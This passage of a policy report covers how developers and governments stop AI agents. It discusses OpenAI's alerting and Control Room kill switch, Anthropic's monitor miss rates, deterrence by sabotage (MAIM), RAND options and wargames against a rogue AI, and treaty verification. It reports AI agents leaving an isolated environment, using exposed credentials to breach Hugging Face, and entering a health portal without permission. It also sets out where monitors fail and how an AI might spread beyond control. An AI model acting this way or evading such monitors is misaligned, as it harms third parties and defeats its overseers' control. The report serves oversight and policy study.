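OpenAI aims to notify human responders within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Responders then have 30 minutes from receiving the page to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, an agent could run for an hour after the monitor detected it. During the July attack, Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 actions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The agents therefore averaged about 180 actions an hour over 10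 to 13 July.

The 30-minute rule still improves on what happened in June, because staff who are unsure must now stop the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, which would bring it closer to its goal of fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result probably overstates how well the monitor works, because OpenAI had studied the same incident to improve the monitoring.

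On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration mistake. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* ("OpenAI suspends training of its most advanced AI models"). The Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva, citing Fortune, reports that the automatic stop failed and engineers had to halt the run by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models until 1 October.

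In November the company introduced Control Room, which is meant to make stopping faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A researcher or a monitoring system can cancel the identifier, and the model's output then ends within 35 seconds.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds start only once a person or program has decided to stop the job. It also notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many false alerts led to a stop. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the company has set the monitor to stop too much or too little.

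### Blocking actions and withdrawing credentials

Anthropic has published more about how often its monitoring fails. For Claude Opus 4.6, it ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times each. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. It therefore caught each of the other 12 in one to nine trials. On average, a single pass caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks, below the 50% that Anthropic gives as its headline figure.

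The company has since added monitors that block an agent's action as it happens, and says they reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. A newer monitor that reviews records afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, the Mythos 5 case. Outside testers have also found gaps in company monitoring.

The table compares the two companies' systems with MuleSoft's credential-blocking tool, Agent Kill Switch.

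| System | What it cuts off | Who or what orders the stop | Reported evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | The model's output for a research job | A researcher or a monitoring system | 35-second limit; no figures on false stops |
| Anthropic's live monitors | A risky action | The monitor | Anthropic's tests on its own incidents |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | The agent's credentials | A human operator | The company's assurance that the block holds |

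An operator can withdraw only the credentials it controls. At Hugging Face, the agents used login details that other people had left exposed online, which OpenAI could not cancel. It could only stop the agents or ask Hugging Face to act.

### When a monitor should act alone

Whether to let a monitor stop an agent without asking anyone depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm from letting a real danger continue, and C the cost of stopping something harmless. Stopping is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

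p > C / (C + H)

If a missed danger would do 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, a monitor should stop the agent whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Waiting for a person to review the decision makes sense if the review is likely to correct a mistake and little can go wrong in the meantime.

Research jobs are a reasonable place to start using AI that can stop agents, because a needless pause wastes computing time and annoys a researcher, while a missed danger can harm another company. But stopping an agent that handles hospital appointments or payments could hurt people who had nothing to do with the alert.

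A monitor that wrongly shut down many machines at once could cause disruption similar to OpenAI's outage in June 2025, which was an accident rather than a safety stop. OpenAI traced the outage to a routine automatic update that cut machines off from the network. ChatGPT's error rate peaked at about 35%, availability of the service that other companies build on fell to 75%, and full recovery took 13 hours.

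If Control Room fails, all the research models that depend on it stop producing output. Its designers accepted the risk of needless stops, and this prevents an agent from running unsupervised. But an attacker who disabled Control Room could also halt the company's research, much like the single point of failure that Nvidia warns about in chips. This design may be acceptable inside a laboratory. For a public service, a safer design might let the monitor pause one agent by itself but require a person to approve any wider stop.

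### Orders, appeals and records

OpenAI says it is clarifying who may pause or terminate an activity and who may approve restarting it. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review the changes. The company writes and interprets its own rules. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts questioned whether OpenAI had twice failed to apply safeguards required by its own framework. In the first case, OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

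A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and would require developers to be able to do so. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that developers would have to report only certain events, and only those outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the Secretary might never have heard about it.

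Appeals have received less attention. OpenAI's plan covers approval for a restart but has no separate appeal for someone whose job was stopped by mistake. A researcher can presumably argue with a manager. A customer might recover money under a contract, but only after the damage is done. A fair appeal would go to someone who had not ordered the stop and would include the monitor's evidence. The agent could stay paused during the appeal, which would do little harm in research but could ruin a business that depends on it.

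Outsiders mostly see the records by invitation. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate its models' behaviour in the July incident. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend this period. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had to ask OpenAI publicly to release details of an attack on his company, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

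Other victims waited longer to be told. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for data on public medicine spending entered an Australian health portal without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. In another case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had been using a small German wiki for about three months, according to Paubox, an email security company. OpenAI said in September that standards for when and how to share such incidents were overdue.

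### Stopping someone else's agents

OpenAI could shut down the agents in July because it owned the models and controlled the machines they ran on. Hugging Face did neither, but it detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced it. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face's own AI was integral to that work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists responses including cancelling credentials, tightening access to its servers and informing the police.

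These measures protected Hugging Face, but the agents kept running at OpenAI and attacked its own research systems between 13 and 19 July. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack, and breaking into the computers it came from would probably have been a crime. Courts can authorise officials to remove malicious software, as they did with PlugX, but that takes preparation.

Finding the agents' owner was the quickest lawful remedy. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it asked about stolen credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies might have made the connection days earlier if AI agents carried an identifier traceable to their owner, or if Hugging Face had known whom to ask about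 that server.

Many companies run agents on a model supplied by another company. The supplier can stop such an agent by cutting off the model's output, and the customer can stop it by withdrawing its credentials. Neither needs the other's consent. Their contract should settle who must warn whom, and who pays if the stop was a mistake.

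## Strategic studies and exercises: disabling a rival's AI, or one beyond control

Rival governments have no agreement on who may stop an AI agent, whereas a supplier and its customer can settle this by contract. Some strategists expect rival governments to sabotage one another's most advanced AI projects. Others have studied how a government might stop a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside human control and that its makers can no longer switch off. No government has publicly done either, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and role-playing exercises.

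### The case for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claim that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

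Their argument starts from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents, for example by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher. A state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to fear a state's attempt to build superintelligence, whether or not that state stays in control of it.

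The route of most concern in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. The paper's example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, running as 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a small lead could become impossible to close.

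A state that feared this outcome could interfere in increasingly serious ways:

- Espionage: reading developers' messages and getting into their phones and buildings.
- Covert sabotage: corrupting a model or its training data, or making its chips fail more often.
- Overt sabotage: deleting code, or launching cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant.
- Physical attack: striking data centres or their power plants.
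- Wider hostilities: attacking many data centres at once, or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because developers are so exposed to the earlier steps. Burying a data centre would not help much, they argue, because insiders and hackers could still reach it. They estimate that it would also take three to five times as long to build and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They conclude that the great powers are already vulnerable in this way and that no treaty is needed to create the vulnerability.

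They do want governments to manage the standoff. States would tell one another how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would protect ordinary commercial AI from attack, and rivals might eventually share off-switches. The proposal intends the standoff to last only until states can agree on something more stable.

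The plan works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, both sides understand what would provoke sabotage, the sabotage sets the project back far enough, and the victim's response stays limited. Critics have questioned all four conditions, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers many of their objections.

### Noticing in time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, is sympathetic to enforcement but doubts this version. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Any such policy assumes that outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

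David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI critique, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. The difference matters because a recursion multiplies the effect of any delay. At the tenfold speed-up in the original example, if an intelligence agency took a month to notice the project, the project would already have made about ten months' worth of progress at the normal pace.

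Outside sensors can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are working on. A rival needs access to the developer's own communications to learn that. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that at most companies this takes only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. If so, a rival can see a great deal today. But a company that expected sabotage would fix its security before it began anything provocative, so the rival would have the least access when it most needed to monitor the work.

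In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also thinks there may be no decisive moment to detect. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years between a scientific discovery and any military use. That would make surprise less dangerous but a threshold harder to identify.

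### Agreeing on a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a threshold, writing that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation entirely by themselves. They add that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested them.

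The comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack blacked out a country, so the two sides would disagree only about whether the blackout was severe enough to cross the threshold. But a laboratory can hand over its research to AI one task at a time, and people can keep approving decisions they no longer really make. A government could therefore sincerely believe it was below the threshold while its rival believed the opposite.

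Talks could narrow that gap. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments start with a vague line, sharpen it through further talks, and agree on earlier lines if a recursion turns out to leave too little time. If talks fail, they say, a government can use early, limited sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far.

That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with covert sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would let an attacker pass off damage as an ordinary fault. But a victim who blames a software bug has received no warning. And once states expect hidden sabotage, they may blame a rival for a bug. RAND Europe found the same confusion between attack and malfunction in its study of military AI.

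### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an attacker might have to disable only a few sites, because the most advanced projects need enormous, conspicuous data centres and a fragile supply of chips. Both could be right, since stopping a single training run is much easier than destroying a country's ability to start another.

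Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf support both sides, since the damage was lasting but work could often move elsewhere. A developer that kept copies of a half-trained model in several places could likewise resume training once it found enough chips. Sabotage would delay training, and the length of the delay would depend on whether the chips survived.

Even effective sabotage may not deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well try. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Let q be the chance that a project survives sabotage, V the value of succeeding, and K the extra cost of trying and failing, compared with never having tried. An attempt is worthwhile if

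qV > (1 − q)K

If leaders think the gain from success would be 20 times the loss from failure, they will try whenever the chance of surviving sabotage is above about 5%. Sabotage would have to work at least 95% of the time to deter them.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence helps even against a government determined to race. Such a government would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. In terms of the inequality, they are mostly trying to raise K. But the surest ways to raise K, physical strikes and threats against things other than AI, are also the most likely to start a war.

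The calculation also assumes that leaders want to win the race. If they fear losing control of the result, V is smaller, and a moderate chance of sabotage might be enough to deter them. MAIM therefore works best between governments that already share that fear, and these are also the most likely to agree on limits without threats.

### Keeping the response limited

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM could be unstable. He and his RAND colleagues warned in an earlier essay that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that nuclear peace during the Cold War rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, which made attacking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

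Hendrycks and Khoja accept that difference and say critics make too much of the nuclear comparison. They argue that the danger comes from the AI race and that states would be tempted to sabotage one another even if nobody had named the practice. Their rules are meant to make such sabotage safer. They even suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

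That reply is partly convincing, since a frightened government might consider sabotage even without a doctrine. But besides describing that temptation, the proposal asks states to build up their means of attacking AI projects and to make their readiness common knowledge. A rival that sees those preparations has a new reason to hide its projects, even if it had no plan to seek dominance.

History partly supports the sceptics. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but Iran could not do comparable damage in return. Neither case shows one great power repeatedly sabotaging another while both keep the conflict limited.

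The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call a threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a bid for total power. Current law supports Rehman and colleagues' view, because training a model is not an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

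*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a formal model of the competition. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In the simplest version of the model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. The outcome gets worse when the model includes decisive new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike. If it includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, they may be able to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading.

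Root's model supports the prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage one another, but not the hope that the result will be stable. As with any model of this kind, its conclusions depend on the payoffs its author assigns. It can show that mutual sabotage follows from certain beliefs about gains and losses, but not that leaders in Washington and Beijing hold those beliefs.

### How monitoring can calm a rival or guide an attack

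Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two uses for monitoring. Spies find out what to sabotage, and inspectors confirm that a data centre is harmless so that nobody sabotages it by mistake. Both need much of the same information. An inspector who checks how much power a data centre draws and how it cools its chips also learns where a cyberattack would do most damage. An inspector who can confirm that a recursion has not started could also tell an attacker when one has.

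The trade-off between transparency and security that limits arms inspections is unusually severe under MAIM, because the inspecting state openly intends to attack if it dislikes what it finds. A government that follows the rules might still admit inspectors to avoid an attack based on bad intelligence, but it would want them to learn as little as possible beyond the answer to the agreed question.

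For that reason, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the inspector could be an AI system, an idea they describe as speculative but increasingly plausible. It would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the site was complying, which would reveal little to an attacker. A human inspector might remember or leak secrets, but the AI could stay inside the data centre. Both governments would have to trust the inspector a great deal, because a wrong report could lead one of them to attack.

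Monitoring inside a project can make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better AI surveillance could help developers catch saboteurs, and that their systems might become very resistant to cyberattack. Rival states could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation the article considers dangerously unstable. Better security has other benefits, such as keeping models out of criminals' hands, but it would remove the mildest ways of enforcing MAIM and leave the most violent.

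Mazarr would welcome that resistance to attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up their intelligence-gathering, and stay roughly level in AI development. Above all, he wants both countries to disperse, conceal and defend their AI facilities so that these are hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, whoever leads the AI race.

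A state that expects to survive an attack has less reason to strike first in a crisis. But concealed and dispersed data centres are harder to inspect, and under MAIM a government that fortified them would be showing hostile intent. If China built a large computing centre inside a mountain, a government following Mazarr's strategy might infer that China was protecting itself, while one following Hendrycks's might infer that it was preparing a bid for dominance. Two governments that followed different strategies could badly misread each other.

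### When nobody controls the AI

A threat to sabotage a country's AI gives its government a reason to hold back. But if the AI has escaped everyone's control, there may be nobody to threaten, and the only option left is to disable it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines how to do this in an extreme scenario where a rogue AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

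Michael Vermeer considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out quickly by itself. He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks local measures would probably be better wherever officials could identify specific targets. He compares electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

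A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components connected to it. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth. Large computing facilities may be among the best-shielded buildings.

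The weapon would also cover too little ground. Each detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 detonations. These would have to be spread out over time so the atmosphere could recover between them. They would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons. If the AI survived in shielded machines or backups, people would have wrecked the power grids and communications they needed to fight it.

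An internet shutdown would try to keep the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines three ways of doing it.

| Method | What officials would need to control | How a capable AI might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the routing system that directs traffic between networks | Nearly all the large backbone companies, many of them outside the United States | Set up its own routes through smaller or private networks |
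| Disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables | Use private links and satellites |

The naming system looks the easiest to shut down, because the three foreign organisations are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But most lookups would keep working for about a day from stored copies, and the system exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers. Disconnecting every exchange point and cable is impossible in practice, though Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. None of these methods would remove the AI from computers it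 had already reached, so people would have to do that without the internet.

### Programs that would hunt a rogue AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than pulses or a shutdown, but he calls it highly speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. Vermeer credits this idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. A second kind, "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

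Digital vermin would have to break into computers, survive there and keep changing faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Vermeer says that, ideally, they would also have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them after the crisis. But the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. He therefore treats it as optional, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. Without the switch, the vermin could keep evolving after the crisis and slow down any computers they infect, including those in hospitals and banks.

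A hunter/killer AI must be strong enough to defeat an adaptable opponent and still stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may be impossible to do both. A hunter that had to wait for permission or stay within fixed limits might lose to a rogue AI that acts freely. If the hunter's makers removed the limits, they would be releasing a second powerful AI that breaks into computers and spreads, and it too could escape their control.

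He does see one advantage for the hunter, since a government could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered machines. If capability depends mainly on computing power, a restrained hunter might still win. That advantage would shrink if the rogue AI had taken over large data centres before anyone noticed.

Vermeer defines his tools as narrow AI with little or no agency, meaning capacity to pursue goals independently. But a program would probably need more agency than that to break into unfamiliar computers and defeat an adaptive opponent, so the definition makes the tools sound safer than their tasks would allow.

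The hunter would also need to recognise its target. Even OpenAI struggled to find all of its own agents after the Hugging Face break-in. A hunter searching strangers' computers for copies that might disguise themselves would have a harder task. If it relied too much on resemblance to the target, it could delete legitimate systems built from the same model.

A program that can enter any network and destroy a particular AI is close to the perfect weapon for MAIM. A rival that learned of its development could not tell whether it was meant for emergencies or for sabotage. If the United States released it in a real crisis, the program would have to enter Chinese data centres to destroy the AI completely, and China might reasonably conclude that the United States was using the emergency to cripple Chinese AI. Vermeer discusses this kind of misunderstanding for nuclear pulses but not for hunting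 programs.

Vermeer suggests combining his options, for example by releasing a hunter and then shutting down parts of the internet. The hunter would go first because a shutdown would also cut it off from its targets and controllers. He admits that even a combination might fail. He is more confident that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis, which would make local and national responses possible, and that preventing such a crisis is far more promising than fighting one.

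### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players asked for the weapons that Vermeer, a co-author of the report, judged inadequate in his own paper a month after the report was published.

Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. They played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend to the president how to respond. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, so the other three runs mostly show how analysts think officials would behave.

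In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

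The players' recommendations depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What it meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China would be a desirable member |
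| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid cooperation would be essential |

These plans are hard to combine. If the United States mobilised against China in the first week and discovered in the second that an AI was to blame, it would have alienated a country whose help it badly needed. Players in all four runs therefore wanted faster ways to trace an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

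The Hugging Face break-in is a small, real example of the same problem. Tracing the attack took about a week. The source turned out to be agents that had exceeded their instructions but that their owner could still stop, which matched none of the suspects in the table. Smith and colleagues record that players also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In this case, that would have been more useful than knowing which country the traffic came from.

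In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, for discussing rogue AI. Such a channel could help with the misunderstandings that a hunting program would cause, if the AI had not compromised it. Players in one run warned that ordinary communications might no longer be trustworthy.

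The exercise exposed gaps in planning. Players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted to shut down particular robots and vehicles, but the companies that made and ran them would have to cooperate, and many of the machines might be imports. They disagreed about whether the public should help by destroying dangerous devices, since people might also smash equipment needed for the recovery.

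But players could recommend a shutdown without having to make it work. A game cannot show whether a rogue AI could be defeated by an electromagnetic pulse or a program designed to hunt it down, or how likely the attack in the scenario is. RAND chose the scenario because the danger could be very large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how a loss of control would unfold.

The scenario also made attribution easier than it might be in reality. In the second turn, players learned for certain who was responsible, whereas a real government might have to act on a guess while intelligence agencies disagreed. RAND plans further runs, some of which may give players a way to trace the attack quickly. Comparing those with the first four could show whether better attribution improves decisions or only makes players more confident. Four runs, with small changes to the scenario between them, are too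 few to show reliable patterns. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a related exercise about AI-designed viruses, with 119 participants.

### Deciding that an incident is an emergency

European officials struggled with an earlier decision. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

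The source of the danger was therefore clear, so attribution mattered less than in the American exercise. Officials instead debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a crisis. They were also reluctant to act against a company their own government had promoted, since that meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

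In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone could download it. The government had been able to pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it had no such leverage over copies on other people's computers. This is a less dramatic way to lose control than a robot insurgency, and it requires no AI with aims of its own. The government would be unable to shut the copies down even if every one of them obeyed its user.

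A year earlier, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already found that governments and companies had no shared way to analyse a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It warned that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the danger. RAND organisations produced both this report and the two sets of exercises, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

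Agreeing on thresholds takes few resources compared with building a hunting program, and it doesn't threaten another country. But officials also need evidence that a threshold has been crossed. In the European exercises, they couldn't reliably assess FlowGPT themselves and had to depend on its developer's voluntary account of the risks, which the developer had an obvious interest in playing down. They wanted their own technical experts who could examine the model.

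## Technical designs and tests: how compliance could be verified

To enforce a rule on AI systems that inspect or disable others, governments need to know whether a system exists, what it can do, how its owner uses it, and whether anyone has changed it since the last inspection. Arms inspectors have experience checking all four for missiles and factories, but software makes it much harder to check what a system can do and whether it has changed. Two drones with identical hardware can behave differently if they run different programs, and reading a trained AI model's files does not reveal everything the model can do. An owner can also load new software minutes after the inspector leaves.

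*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers the widest range of possible agreements. It makes four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may quickly get much more out of the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. A method that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

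| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

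These ratings are expert judgements, not trial results. Interceptor drones and armed bodyguard satellites are in the last row, where the prospects are worst.

### Showing that a system exists

Verification usually starts with a state's own list of its data centres, satellites or weapons. Tracking and satellite images help check the list but reveal little about what a satellite carries or what a data centre is computing.

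Establishing that the list is complete is harder, as nuclear inspectors found. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can demonstrate an ability by using it but can hardly prove that no secret team is working on something. Counting a scarce ingredient, such as AI chips, helps. If a country has bought a million chips and inspectors can account for 990,000, a hidden project can have at most 10,000 of them. Counting chips is feasible because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production. The count would miss chips from a secret factory, and it would be harder to maintain if it had to include powerful gaming chips.

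In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that a government could also cheat by moving chips to a secret data centre and blaming smugglers for their disappearance. That excuse is plausible only while real smuggling is common, so better policing of ordinary smuggling would make state cheating easier to spot.

Chip counts are of little use for interceptor drones, some of which run on ordinary processors, or for a finished program that its owner can copy.

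### Inspecting only the parts that matter

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that inspectors examine only part of a weapon to check that AI does not control the functions that a treaty reserves for people. Those functions would be in "verification zones", whose code and hardware inspectors could examine. Inspectors would never see the "quarantine zones" and would assume that AI runs them. Experts had long assumed that inspectors would have to read all of a weapon's software, which no army would allow.

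His example is a drone that must not use force without a human decision. The weapon-release system is a verification zone, while the fuel system stays closed. Inspectors trace where the order to fire can come from. The drone complies if the order can come only from an open part that relays an operator's command, because an AI might be giving any order that comes from a closed part.

Engineers could separate the zones by not wiring them together. Where zones must communicate, every instruction could pass through a checkpoint, a program short enough for an inspector to understand. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon system but block an order to fire. Mittelsteadt expects that most existing weapons would need to be redesigned, that checkpoints could slow them down, and that greater openness would help hackers.

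This method works best when the dangerous act requires its own hardware, such as a bomb release. A drone or satellite that rams its target has no such hardware, because it uses the same engines to attack and to fly.

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for specialised AI chips as a quicker check. A weapon-release system that neither contains such a chip nor connects to one probably isn't under AI control. He acknowledges that small drones may not need specialised chips, and SkyFall's interceptor software already runs on ordinary processors. The check may still work for large aircraft that need much faster computing.

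Another approach is to show that a device has too little memory, processing power or electricity to operate by itself. Harack and colleagues consider this technically possible but politically doubtful, because almost any disclosed detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

### Checking how a system is used

For data centres, Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a state's computing without seeing its secrets:

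1. As the chips work, trusted hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment" to the data and code. This is a short string that fixes what they were without revealing them.
2. The other state receives the commitments.
3. Later, the first state sends the real records to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and can inspect. Software there confirms that the records match the commitments.
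4. Agreed tests run on the records, and only the verdict leaves the building.

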